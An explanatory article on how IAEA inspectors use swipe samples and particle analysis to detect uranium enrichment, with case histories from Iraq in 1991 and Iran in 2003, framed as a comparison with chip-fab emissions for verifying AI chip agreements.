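# Environmental sampling at uranium enrichment sites compared with chemical emissions from chip fabs

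## What are enrichment plants and chip fabs, and why look for what they release?

A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of one isotope in uranium to make reactor fuel or the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. A fab, short for fabrication plant, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Both depend on gaseous fluorine compounds, and both release some of the material they handle. Microscopic uranium particles settle on surfaces in and around an enrichment plant, and part of the gas fed into a fab's machines leaves through the exhaust.

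Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, already use such traces. In environmental sampling, as described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors collect material such as dust, air, water, soil or vegetation, and laboratories search it for traces of nuclear activity. Inspectors usually take swipe samples, wiping a surface with a very clean cloth to pick up particles. In Iran in 2003, swipe samples picked up enriched uranium. Scientists measure fab gases in the atmosphere because many of these gases are powerful greenhouse gases. Whether those measurements could also help verify an agreement on AI chips is a newer question.

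### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Only U-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself, and most reactors need a higher concentration of it than natural uranium contains. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren writes that around 5% U-235 is best for today's ordinary power reactors and that weapon designers prefer about 93%. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium as low enriched if it contains less than 20% U-235, and as highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it contains 20% or more.

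The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by mass, using uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uranium Enrichment* gives two reasons for using UF6: it is a gas at temperatures that suit an industrial process, and fluorine has only one natural isotope. The fluorine therefore adds the same mass to every molecule, and any difference in mass between two molecules comes from the uranium. A molecule with U-235 has a mass of about 349 atomic mass units, only slightly less than one with U-238, at about 352.

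A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder spinning at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The rotation pushes the heavier molecules harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. Pipes carry that gas forward to the next centrifuge and send the depleted gas back to the previous one. A single machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade.

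Two quantities give the size of an enrichment job. One is the feed. If the feed, the product and the depleted leftovers (the "tails") contain fractions *x*f, *x*p and *x*t of U-235, then conservation of mass fixes the kilograms of feed *F* for each kilogram of product *P*:

*F/P* = (*x*p − *x*t) / (*x*f − *x*t)

The other is separative work, the amount of sorting that the plant has to do whatever machines it uses. Its unit is the separative work unit, or SWU. With *T* for the mass of the tails, all masses in kilograms:

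SWU = *P·V*(*x*p) + *T·V*(*x*t) − *F·V*(*x*f), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches purity in either one. Holdren works out three cases, all with tails of 0.3%:

| To make 1 kg of uranium at | Starting from | Feed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% U-235 | natural uranium | 11.75 kg | 7.29 SWU |
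| 93% U-235 | natural uranium | 232 kg | 202 SWU |
| 93% U-235 | 5% enriched uranium | 19.7 kg | 58.0 SWU |

The last case is why arms controllers worry about reactor fuel. Making 19.7 kg of 5% uranium takes 143.6 SWU, so a state that starts from reactor fuel has already done 71% of the work of reaching weapon grade. Most of the effort goes into removing U-238 early on. Of the 232 kg of natural uranium needed for each kilogram of weapon-grade product, about 212 kg has been removed as tails by the time the enrichment reaches 5%.

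Cascades for reactor fuel and for weapons also use the same centrifuges, and differ in how the operator connects them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, which some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply. By Holdren's figures, that capacity would also enrich the uranium for about 15 bombs a year of the simplest design, at 50 kg of HEU each, or about twice as many of a more efficient design. Commercial plants are far bigger. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, of Princeton University, considered a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tSWU (4 million SWU) a year, enough for roughly 27 such reactors. If the operator reconfigured one eighth of it and used ten days' worth of previously produced uranium enriched to 5%, the plant could make 17 "significant quantities" of weapon-usable material a month.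 A significant quantity is the IAEA's planning figure for the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For HEU, it is 25 kg of contained U-235.

Enriching uranium does not in itself break any rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and in return the members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. A state breaks the rules by misusing an enrichment plant or hiding it.

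Enrichment plants are easier to hide now that centrifuges have replaced gaseous diffusion, which pushed UF6 through hundreds of porous barriers and used enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant that supplies a large reactor draws only about 2 megawatts. By Holdren's figures, enriching the uranium for one simple bomb over a year would take an average of less than 200 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a light-industrial building. Because power consumption does little to reveal such a plant, traces of uranium matter more for detecting it.

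### What a fab does

A fab builds chips up in layers on a silicon wafer by repeating a cycle of steps. Li describes the cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (2023), written for ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. First, the fab deposits a thin film of material on the wafer. It then coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, the resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light. Developing the resist washes part of it away, uncovering the film beneath where the pattern requires. Etching removes the uncovered film with a chemical bath or, in "dry" etching, with reactive gases. The fab strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and begins again. At some layers, it also fires ions into the silicon to adjust its conductivity. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*,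 and going from design to mass production can take four months.

Chip fabs use fluorine for etching and cleaning. EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* (2026) explains that an electrical discharge breaks up a fluorinated gas and frees fluorine atoms, which attack the exposed film. Fluorine works well because it turns solid silicon into a gas that pumps can remove. Fluorine atoms also remove the build-up that deposition machines leave on their own chamber walls when they coat wafers. US reporting rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, list a third use, clearing residue from wafers. Some of the fluorinated gas always passes through unreacted.

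"Leading-edge" describes fabs that use the most advanced manufacturing processes of their day, so the standard changes over time. At present the clearest marker is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest details with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with up to 365 nanometres for simpler chips. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025) puts their price at more than $150 million each. EUV is an imperfect marker because fabs without it can still advance to some extent. Li notes that better etching lets chipmakers pattern one layer two or four times to get smaller features. Fabs that have EUV also use it only for the most critical layers, and much of the work in a leading-edge fab is the same deposition, etching and cleaning as in a fab for much simpler chips.

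AI accelerators, the specialised processors used in data centres to train and run large AI models, must be made in leading-edge fabs. Most firms that design them, such as Nvidia and AMD, own no fabs and pay a contract manufacturer to make the chips. One such manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

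### Why an agreement on AI might need to know where chips come from

Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes computing power the most practical thing for governments to control. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell them, officials can count them, and few companies can make them. Proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. A count of chips could miss those made at fabs that aren't on the states' list.

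Nuclear history gives a reason to take that list seriously. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that the IAEA's earlier system focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Evidence that works well for checking a declared site may be useless for finding a secret one, and vice versa.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a covert chip supply chain as very difficult to build, and suggests that whistleblowers and regulation might be enough to expose one. That seems right for a fab that depends on EUV machines, which only one company supplies. It is less reassuring about fabs that could use older equipment a state already owns, and it doesn't address declared fabs. An agreement might require a declared fab to stand idle or keep its output under a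 ceiling, and inspectors would then want evidence of whether it was running and how much it was producing.

### Four questions for any trace

After a laboratory detects a substance in a sample, investigators must still answer at least four questions before they can conclude that a state has broken an agreement.

Whether the substance can be detected depends on the instrument, how much the site releases, and how much is already present from other sources.

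A substance found at a site may have come from somewhere else, because wind carries gases across borders and particles travel on equipment and people. IAEA inspectors wipe their own hands and clothing before they enter a site so that they can later rule out having brought in any uranium they find.

Even in the nuclear case, finding UF6 is not enough to identify the activity that released it, because several enrichment processes use it, as do other steps in making nuclear fuel.

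Whether that activity is forbidden can depend on what the state has declared. Uranium enriched to 5% is lawful in a declared and inspected plant, but grounds for alarm in a building that the state has called a warehouse. The question is harder for AI. AMC Insights (2026) contrasts sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train medical models or cyberweapons. A leading-edge fab raises the same problem one step earlier, since it can make phone processors and AI accelerators by closely related processes.

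Answering the question about activity depends on what nuclear analysts call specificity, which is how strongly a signal points to one activity and away from innocent explanations. The IAEA keeps an internal reference work on the nuclear fuel cycle called the Physical Model. In it, staff and consultants rate each indicator as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to one step. Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, point out that specificity isn't the only reason an indicator matters. UF6 has low specificity for any single process, but an inspector would always want to know about it. They suggest also rating how necessary an indicator is. A centrifuge builder can make rotors from maraging steel or carbon fibre, so the absence of one of these materials proves little.

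This idea can be expressed as a ratio, the probability of seeing the signal if the suspected activity is under way divided by the probability of seeing it if the activity is not. A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds that the activity is under way by 100. A ratio near 1 hardly changes those odds, so even a precise measurement from a very sensitive instrument can be almost worthless as evidence if innocent sources give the same reading.

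### Three distances

An instrument's distance from the source affects all of this. On-site measurements are taken inside the site or at its stacks, near-site measurements from just outside the fence to about ten kilometres away, and remote measurements from tens of kilometres away or more.

A plume thins out with distance, and more emissions from unrelated sources mix into it. An on-site sample is usually the strongest evidence, but inspectors can collect one only if the site has already been identified and they are allowed in. A remote station may not need permission from the state it observes, and it can detect sites that nobody suspected.

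The IAEA's terms divide sampling slightly differently. "Location specific" environmental sampling covers a named place and its immediate vicinity, which includes on-site work and the closest part of near-site work. "Wide area" environmental sampling covers a set of locations across a region to look for undeclared activity, and is the closest official term to remote measurement. The legal difference is large, because the IAEA may not seek access to places for wide-area sampling until its Board of Governors has approved the technique and procedures and the IAEA has consulted the state concerned.

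Enriched uranium is scarce in the environment, but analysts can learn a lot from a single particle about the process that made it. The gases that chip fabs release are plentiful enough for monitoring stations to measure across whole regions, and they have many lawful sources.

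## How does a wiped cloth show that uranium has been enriched?

### From leak to dust

Centrifuge plants keep their UF6 below atmospheric pressure, so a leaky pipe tends to let air in rather than uranium out. Some gas still escapes through routine handling, equipment failures and mistakes. In *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches*, Boyer, Anheier and colleagues (2013) estimate that a large plant loses about 0.1 kg of UF6 a year. That is very little for such a plant, but it contains enough uranium for more than ten trillion particles one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide.

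Escaped UF6 reacts quickly with moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2 H2O → UO2F2 + 4 HF

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) drifts away as a gas. The uranium ends up in uranyl fluoride (UO2F2), a solid that forms particles about a micrometre across or smaller. These settle on floors, pipes and tools, and air currents and people carry them into neighbouring rooms. The reaction does not change the mix of isotopes, so each particle has the same share of U-235 as the gas it came from. Because a cascade holds gas at every enrichment level from the depleted tails to the final product, its dust can cover the same range.

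The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) that an operator was unlikely to remove every particle, even by washing thoroughly.

### Taking the sample

Inspectors wipe the places where escaped uranium is most likely to have settled, such as the points where workers connect UF6 cylinders, the joints in cascade pipework, service carts, and tools in the maintenance area. They usually use a 10 cm by 10 cm cotton cloth. David Donohue, then head of the IAEA's Clean Laboratory, explained why inspectors use cloth in the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). A cloth is much easier to carry than a kilogram of soil, it contains very little uranium of its own, and inspectors can take several samples from the same spot. The traces in soil and plants outside a building are also far more diluted.

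Two inspectors divide the work to avoid contaminating the sample. One handles only clean supplies, and the other does the wiping. The "clean" inspector spreads out aluminium foil as a work surface, hands over a fresh cloth, and holds open a small bag for the used cloth without touching the cloth. That bag goes into a second bag, which stays sealed until it reaches the analytical laboratory. The team takes at least four swipes at each sampling point, and the kit has spares in case the state wants its own set. All this takes 15 to 30 minutes.

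Inspectors can also wipe several places and treat the cloths as one composite sample. This raises the chance of picking up some uranium, but they can't later tell which place it came from. At a new plant, inspectors first collect a large set of baseline samples. After that, IAEA guidance suggests one to three samples a month for a big centrifuge plant.

The samples go to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff first measure gamma rays through the unopened bags and use X-rays to estimate how much uranium each cloth carries. They replace the sample's identity with a code and send duplicate cloths to laboratories in different countries. They also include blank cloths and cloths with known contents, so they can estimate how often each laboratory reports uranium on a blank or misses it on a cloth that carries it.

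### Averages and single particles

Laboratories can analyse a cloth in two ways. In the first, bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole sample, add a precisely known amount of a different uranium isotope as a reference, and purify the uranium. They put a drop of the solution on a metal filament and heat the filament to more than 1,600°C inside a mass spectrometer. The heat turns uranium atoms into charged ions, a magnetic field sorts the ions by mass, and a detector measures their relative amounts. This technique, thermal ionisation mass spectrometry (TIMS), can measure less than a billionth of a gram of uranium.

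Bulk analysis gives an average over all the uranium on the cloth. Suppose a cloth from a declared plant carries 3,001 uranium particles of equal mass, 3,000 enriched to 4% and one to 60%. The average is 4.02%, which would be expected at a plant that makes reactor fuel. Particle analysis measures the particles one by one, so the 60% particle would be easy to distinguish from the rest.

The Office of Technology Assessment rated particle analysis as more sensitive, while the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, from 2021, rates bulk analysis as more sensitive. They seem to disagree, but they are probably using "sensitive" in different senses. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium on the cloth together, including specks too small to measure separately, whereas particle analysis is better at finding one unusual grain among many ordinary ones. The IAEA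 always has particle analysis done and often adds bulk analysis.

### How a laboratory measures one particle

The main technique is secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS). A technician moves dust from the cloth onto a small flat disc and places the disc in a vacuum chamber. A beam of ions, often oxygen, hits the disc and knocks atoms off the particles. Some of these atoms leave with an electric charge, so an electric field can pull them into a magnet. The magnet bends the paths of lighter ions more sharply, so a detector can count U-235 and U-238 separately.

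An imaging version of the instrument also records where each ion came from. It makes one picture per isotope of an area about 150 micrometres across, and each uranium particle appears as a bright spot. Comparing a spot's counts in the U-235 and U-238 pictures gives that particle's enrichment. According to the IAEA Bulletin, an automated run can cover more than 200 such areas and several thousand uranium particles. Analysts also have to watch for molecules that can be mistaken for an isotope, such as U-235 with a hydrogen atom attached, which has nearly the same mass as U-236.

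The fission-track method uses the fact that slow neutrons readily split U-235:

1. A technician spreads the particles in a thin film against a sheet of plastic and puts it in a research reactor.
2. Neutrons split some of the U-235 atoms, and the fragments leave trails of damage in the plastic.
3. A chemical bath widens the trails until they are visible under a microscope, where a star-shaped cluster marks the position of a particle.
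4. The technician picks out that particle, puts it on a filament and measures its isotopes by TIMS.

A dense cluster of tracks can come from a large particle or a highly enriched one, so the last step is necessary. The method is good at finding highly enriched particles in a lot of ordinary dust, because U-238 contributes almost nothing to the tracks. But it is slow and needs a reactor, and the IAEA leaves it to partner laboratories.

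In *Keys to the Nuclear File* (2002), the IAEA put its detection limit at about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram. By 2021 an IAEA analyst described it as below a picogram. A worked example shows how much information such a small amount contains. A sphere one micrometre wide has a volume of 0.52 cubic micrometres. If it consists of uranium oxide with a density of 8.3 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs about 4.3 picograms. Uranium makes up 85% of that, or 3.7 picograms. Dividing by the mass of a uranium atom gives about 9.3 billion atoms. (A fresh particle of uranyl fluoride is less dense and would hold about 30% fewer.)

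| Share of U-235 | U-235 atoms in the particle | U-235 atoms per 1,000 atoms of U-238 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 65 million | 7 |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 370 million | 42 |
| 60% (highly enriched) | 5.6 billion | 1,500 |

No instrument counts every atom. With *N* counts, the random error is roughly 1/√*N* of the result. If the instrument registers one atom in a thousand, the natural particle gives 65,000 counts of U-235 and an error of about 0.4%. A particle a tenth as wide has a thousandth of the atoms and gives only 65 counts, with an error of about 12%. That error is still small enough to easily distinguish natural uranium from uranium enriched to 60%.

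Natural uranium has almost the same share of U-235 everywhere on Earth. The known exception is ore in Gabon, which has less because a natural chain reaction used some up more than a billion years ago. A particle with 4% or 60% U-235 must therefore have come from an enrichment plant. This makes it extremely specific evidence of enrichment, but much less specific evidence that enrichment happened where the inspector wiped, since the particle may have come from elsewhere. The IAEA does not base conclusions on one particle. Donohue said in *Keys to the Nuclear File* that he would expect to find more than five if somebody had worked with uranium at a site.

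### What the rarer isotopes add

Natural uranium also contains a trace of U-234, usually 52 to 54 atoms per million, though some ores have several more. This variation can help analysts work out which ore the uranium came from. The ratio of U-234 to U-235 can also indicate how the uranium was enriched. Centrifuges and diffusion plants concentrate both isotopes together because both are lighter than U-238. Electromagnetic and laser methods can separate U-235 from U-234, so they leave a different ratio. An unusual ratio at a centrifuge plant might also reveal that the operator had fed in undeclared enriched uranium or had re-enriched old tails.

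U-236 forms in a reactor when a U-235 atom absorbs a neutron without splitting. If it turns up in an enrichment plant, the plant has handled uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, and somebody has probably also separated plutonium from that fuel. U-236 can persist in the equipment for years and contaminate later batches, so its presence may reflect the plant's past operations more than its current ones. Together, the shares of U-234, U-235 and U-236 form an isotopic fingerprint that analysts can compare with a state's declarations and with uranium from known sources.

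A particle's age would help to show whether the enrichment happened before or after a state promised to stop. Chemical purification removes thorium from uranium, and U-234 then decays into thorium-230, so in principle the amount of thorium-230 in a particle shows how long ago someone last purified the uranium. But U-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so very little thorium builds up in a few years. Ten years after purification, the natural particle in the example above would contain about 14 atoms of thorium-230, and a weapon-grade particle of the same size, with perhaps 1% U-234, would contain around 2,600. Laboratories can date plutonium more easily because one of its isotopes decays much faster. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that its own laboratory and its partners were still developing the ability to date uranium particles.

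### Why the IAEA adopted the method after Iraq

The IAEA took up environmental sampling because its inspectors had missed an Iraqi weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, even though part of it was on the same sites where they were checking declared material. The ceasefire gave UN inspectors much wider access, but by the time they arrived, Iraq had removed much of the incriminating equipment and prepared innocent explanations for the rest.

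Inspectors in Iraq wiped surfaces and collected soil, plants, water and building materials, taking 464 samples on the first eight inspections of 1991. Laboratories found enriched uranium, although nobody had known that Iraq could enrich it. They also found uranium with extremely little U-235. Commercial plants normally leave about 0.3% U-235 in their tails, because removing more is not worth the effort. Uranium with far less than that pointed to electromagnetic or laser separation.

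Iraq had built calutrons, which bend a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field and collect the isotopes separately. A calutron works like a mass spectrometer, but on a much larger scale. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so experts at first found it hard to believe that anyone would choose them. After three inspections, the laboratory results and other evidence forced Iraqi officials to admit to the programme. Inspectors later recovered calutron parts, and one sample from a collector contained only 0.06% U-235.

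IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed the Iraqi work, but that may be too confident. The Office pointed out that Iraq might have kept its secret facilities away from the declared ones if it had known inspectors would take samples. Separate sites would have made the programme more expensive and perhaps easier to find in other ways, though, so sampling would still have put pressure on Iraq.

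The IAEA began a programme to strengthen its inspections in 1993, ran field trials in cooperating countries, and introduced environmental sampling as an inspection measure in 1996. Soon afterwards, it tested the method at Capenhurst in England, where the enrichment company Urenco was starting a new centrifuge plant. Boyer and colleagues recount that the IAEA sampled the halls when they held only natural uranium, again as production began at 3.4% enrichment, and again as the plant reached its 5.1% maximum. The enrichment of the particles matched the plant's at each stage. The trial showed that swipes of leaked particles record a plant's history well under normal operation, but because Urenco was cooperating and had nothing to hide, it did not test how well the method works when someone tries to suppress the leaks.

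### Laboratories and waiting times

In 2024 the IAEA collected 633 environmental samples and had 1,240 subsamples analysed. Besides its own laboratories, it could use 26 qualified outside laboratories to analyse environmental samples and nuclear material. These are in 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and at the European Commission. The United Kingdom has two, at Preston and Aldermaston, according to its National Nuclear Laboratory, UKNNL (2026). Spreading the work makes it harder for any one government to influence a result, particularly as the laboratories don't know where a sample came from.

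Demand for sample analysis has grown faster than laboratory capacity. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade. The IAEA's own laboratory can handle no more than 20% of them, and qualifying a new outside laboratory usually takes two to five years. On average, a sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* (Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues, 2023) describes pressure on the people who interpret the results as well.

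The IAEA aims to detect undeclared production of highly enriched uranium within a month. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2013 that routine sampling could not meet this target. They estimated that shipping, processing and analysis took at least a month, even though a laboratory could finish its own part in two weeks if it gave the sample priority. In the time routine sampling takes, a large plant reconfigured as Goldston and colleagues described could make enough uranium for many bombs.

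One proposed remedy is to leave an automatic air sampler inside the plant. In a test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, a device that drew in air and trapped charged particles on plates collected over 1,000 times as much uranium as surfaces left in the same chamber. Somebody would still have to analyse the plates, but an instrument on site could give a quick warning and help inspectors decide where to swipe. Leaving the machine unattended would also give the operator more opportunity to tamper with it, so its designers added sensors for movement, light and blocked airflow.

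### False alarms and missed material

Contamination is a constant problem because swipes are so sensitive. In Iraq, a scientist from an American weapons laboratory apparently left particles from his workplace at several sites, where inspectors later collected them. At one centrifuge plant, suspicious enriched particles turned out to have come from a disused diffusion plant next door. An inspector who handles highly enriched fuel at a research reactor one day could carry some of it into a plant that makes power-reactor fuel the next. Swipes of the inspectors' clothing can reveal this kind of contamination, but they cannot rule out particles that arrived on second-hand equipment. To rule those out, investigators need other evidence, such as the equipment's history and samples from its previous owner, and they spent years on this question in Iran.

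False negatives are harder to notice than false positives. The method can only detect uranium that has escaped, and it suits enrichment plants because they handle a gas that turns to fine dust when it leaks. Sealed solids shed much less, so a closed cylinder of UF6, a welded fuel rod or a metal component in a clean container might pass through a storeroom and leave nothing for a cloth to pick up. Even when a swipe finds highly enriched particles, it gives no reliable measure of how much the plant made, because the number of particles depends on leaks, cleaning and where the inspector wiped.

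## What did the samples taken in Iran in 2003 prove?

In 2003, swipes from two Iranian sites picked up enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared, but they did not show who had enriched it. The IAEA spent more than two years on that question and needed interviews, documents and centrifuge parts from Pakistan, as well as laboratory results, to answer most of it.

The main record is a series of reports from Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, to its Board of Governors. The reports of June, August and November 2003 are all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

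### How inspectors came to the two sites

The IAEA did not find either place through swipe samples. In August 2002, the media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. ElBaradei asked Iran about it the next month and arranged to visit in October, but did not go until February 2003. Iran then declared two centrifuge plants under construction at Natanz. One was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already in place, and the other was a commercial plant for over 50,000.

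Iran had not necessarily broken a rule by not reporting the construction. Under its arrangement with the IAEA at the time, it did not have to supply design information until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. On 26 February 2003, Iran accepted a stricter version, which requires a state to notify the IAEA as soon as it decides to build.

During the same visit, the IAEA raised open-source information about possible enrichment at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, the complex had previously been identified as a watch factory. Iranian officials said that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but that the centrifuge programme had never used nuclear material there or anywhere else in Iran.

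The IAEA had no clear right to visit a workshop that made centrifuge parts or take samples there, because it did not count as a nuclear facility under Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran argued that it had to allow this only under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and it did not yet have one in force. The IAEA could only appeal to Iran's stated policy of transparency.

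Iran at first refused to allow sampling. In March, it let inspectors into part of the site but kept them out of one building, saying that it was used for storage and that no keys were available. Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May but took no samples. In July, Iran turned down another request to take samples. It agreed to one during a visit on 9–12 August, nearly six months after the IAEA first raised the subject.

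By then, the building had changed considerably. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory. In its August 2003 report, the IAEA warned that the changes might make the samples less accurate. In its November 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, it wrote that Iran had renovated part of the workshop "in order to prevent detection of the use of nuclear material". Iran had also dismantled the equipment and moved it to another company's premises in Tehran.

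### What the laboratories found

Access to Natanz was much easier. From March 2003, inspectors took baseline samples at the pilot plant. Some came from the plant's chemical traps, which catch uranium gas before it can reach the pumps or the exhaust. Laboratories found HEU particles, and the IAEA gave Iran the results on 11 June.

Iran first fed UF6 into a centrifuge at the plant on 25 June. If that date is right, the plant could not have made the particles, so objects or people must have carried them in. This is an advantage of sampling before a plant starts. A year later, inspectors would have had to distinguish the same particles from the plant's own dust.

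By November, the laboratories had found natural uranium, low enriched uranium (LEU) and at least two more types of HEU in further samples. Swipes from different centrifuge casings also gave different results, so the IAEA asked Iran whether the casings had different manufacturing histories.

Even after the renovation at Kalaye, the August samples contained both HEU and LEU particles, and the IAEA presented these results to Iran on 16 September. Neither type was consistent with Iran's declared inventory. Inspectors found particles enriched to 36% in one room of the workshop, according to Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet*, which cites a February 2004 IAEA report.

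An unnamed diplomat quoted in Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran* said the samples contained "only individual particles" of enriched uranium, and that these had come from imported centrifuges. The results showed that enriched uranium missing from Iran's declarations had reached surfaces at both sites, but not that Iran had ever held a usable quantity of it.

### Imported dust or Iranian enrichment?

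In August 2003, Iranian officials said the HEU must have arrived on centrifuge components bought abroad. The other main possibility was that Iran had enriched the uranium itself, at Kalaye or an undiscovered site, and then moved contaminated equipment to Natanz.

The IAEA had reason to take the contamination claim seriously. It had looked into a similar one that summer, after samples from a research reactor's shielded cells and an isotope laboratory in Tehran showed undeclared depleted uranium. Iran suggested that the uranium had come from shielded containers supplied by other countries. The IAEA compared the particles with samples taken in those countries and concluded that the containers could have been the source.

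For centrifuges, though, the same defence contradicted Iran's earlier account. In February, its officials had described the enrichment programme as indigenous and based on published information. To blame the HEU on imported parts, they had to admit importing them. Whichever explanation was true, at least one of Iran's earlier statements was false.

The samples were likely to contain particles of highly enriched uranium (HEU) whether Iran had secretly made HEU or had bought used parts from someone who had. The particles were probably about as likely in either case, so finding them did little to show which had happened. To find out, the IAEA needed to know which parts carried which particles, and whether the isotopes matched uranium from the supplier's plants.

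Even the first of these was hard to interpret, because uranium dust spreads between parts when people store or assemble them together. An official quoted in Dawn complained that Iran had moved so much contaminated equipment that finding particles at another site would reveal little.

Iran said on 1 November that it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2%. A rough calculation shows how far that is from the 36% particles. Each stage of a cascade multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by roughly the same factor, so the number of stages depends on the logarithm of the total increase. The ratio is about 0.0072 in natural uranium, 0.0121 at 1.2% enrichment and 0.56 at 36%. Getting to 1.2% therefore means multiplying the natural ratio by about 1.7, and getting to 36% means multiplying it by about 78:

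ln(78) / ln(1.7) ≈ 8

A cascade that reaches 36% needs about eight times as many stages in a row as one that reaches 1.2%. Iran later told the IAEA that it had fed uranium into no more than 19 machines at Kalaye. That is very few for making HEU, although an operator could collect the product and run it through the same machines again.

The amount of uranium does not settle the question. Iran eventually said that it had used 1.9 kg of UF6 in its tests, which contains about 1.3 kg of uranium, including 9 grams of U-235. That is too little for a bomb but enough for trillions of particles a micrometre wide. The physics therefore supported Iran's explanation only if Iran was telling the truth about how many machines it had run, and if it had no other enrichment site.

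### What Iran admitted, and what prompted it

Iran changed its account of several matters during 2003. The table draws on the IAEA's three reports from that year.

| Subject | Iran's earlier account | Iran's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the centrifuge programme | Began in 1997, using published information | Began in 1985, with foreign drawings from around 1987 and about 2,000 imported components (August) |
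| Centrifuge tests | No nuclear material | Tests with UF6 at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002, reaching 1.2% enrichment (October) |
| 1.9 kg of missing UF6 | Escaped through leaking valves | Used in the Kalaye tests (October) |
| Centrifuges from Kalaye | Scrapped (early October) | In storage elsewhere in Tehran (late October) |
| Experiments to make UF4, a step towards UF6 | None | Laboratory experiments in the 1990s (August) |

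Swipes were one of several reasons for these changes. In March, inspectors discovered that UF6 was missing when they found that a cylinder Iran had imported in 1991 was lighter than it should have been. Iran blamed faulty valves and later added that summer temperatures in the storage area reached 55°C. The IAEA challenged this explanation on technical grounds.

IAEA centrifuge specialists who visited Iran in June recognised the machines at Natanz as an early European design. They judged that nobody could have developed them to that level from published information and computer simulation alone, and therefore thought Iran must have tested centrifuges with UF6. They reached this view by examining the machines and questioning the engineers, three months before the IAEA presented the Kalaye results.

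Political pressure was also growing. On 12 September, the Board asked Iran to cooperate fully by the end of October. Iran admitted the Kalaye tests in a letter dated 21 October, the same day it issued a joint statement on its nuclear programme with the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In the letter, Iran also disclosed a laser enrichment programme and the separation of a small amount of plutonium, neither of which the Kalaye and Natanz particles had revealed.

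It is hard to say how much of this Iran would have admitted without the swipes. The swipes gave the IAEA a specific result that Iran had to explain, and Iran's explanation led the IAEA to request parts lists, purchase histories and access to the old machines. Inspectors finally saw those machines on 30 and 31 October and took samples from them. They also interviewed the man who had run centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001. He had no detailed technical reports to offer but produced his personal notebooks.

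The link between a sample and an admission is clearest in the UF4 case. Iran had repeatedly denied making UF4. In July, laboratories found undeclared depleted UF4 in waste from one of its research sites, and on 19 August Iran acknowledged the experiments. This result came from waste rather than a swipe and contradicted a specific denial, whereas Iran could still offer another explanation for the HEU particles.

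In its November 2003 report, the IAEA found that Iran had failed to report its use of UF6 at Kalaye, the enriched and depleted uranium this produced, and the test facility. It based those findings on activities that Iran had by then acknowledged. The IAEA still listed the source of the HEU and LEU particles as an urgent open question. It said it had so far found no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme, but would need time to conclude that the whole programme was peaceful.

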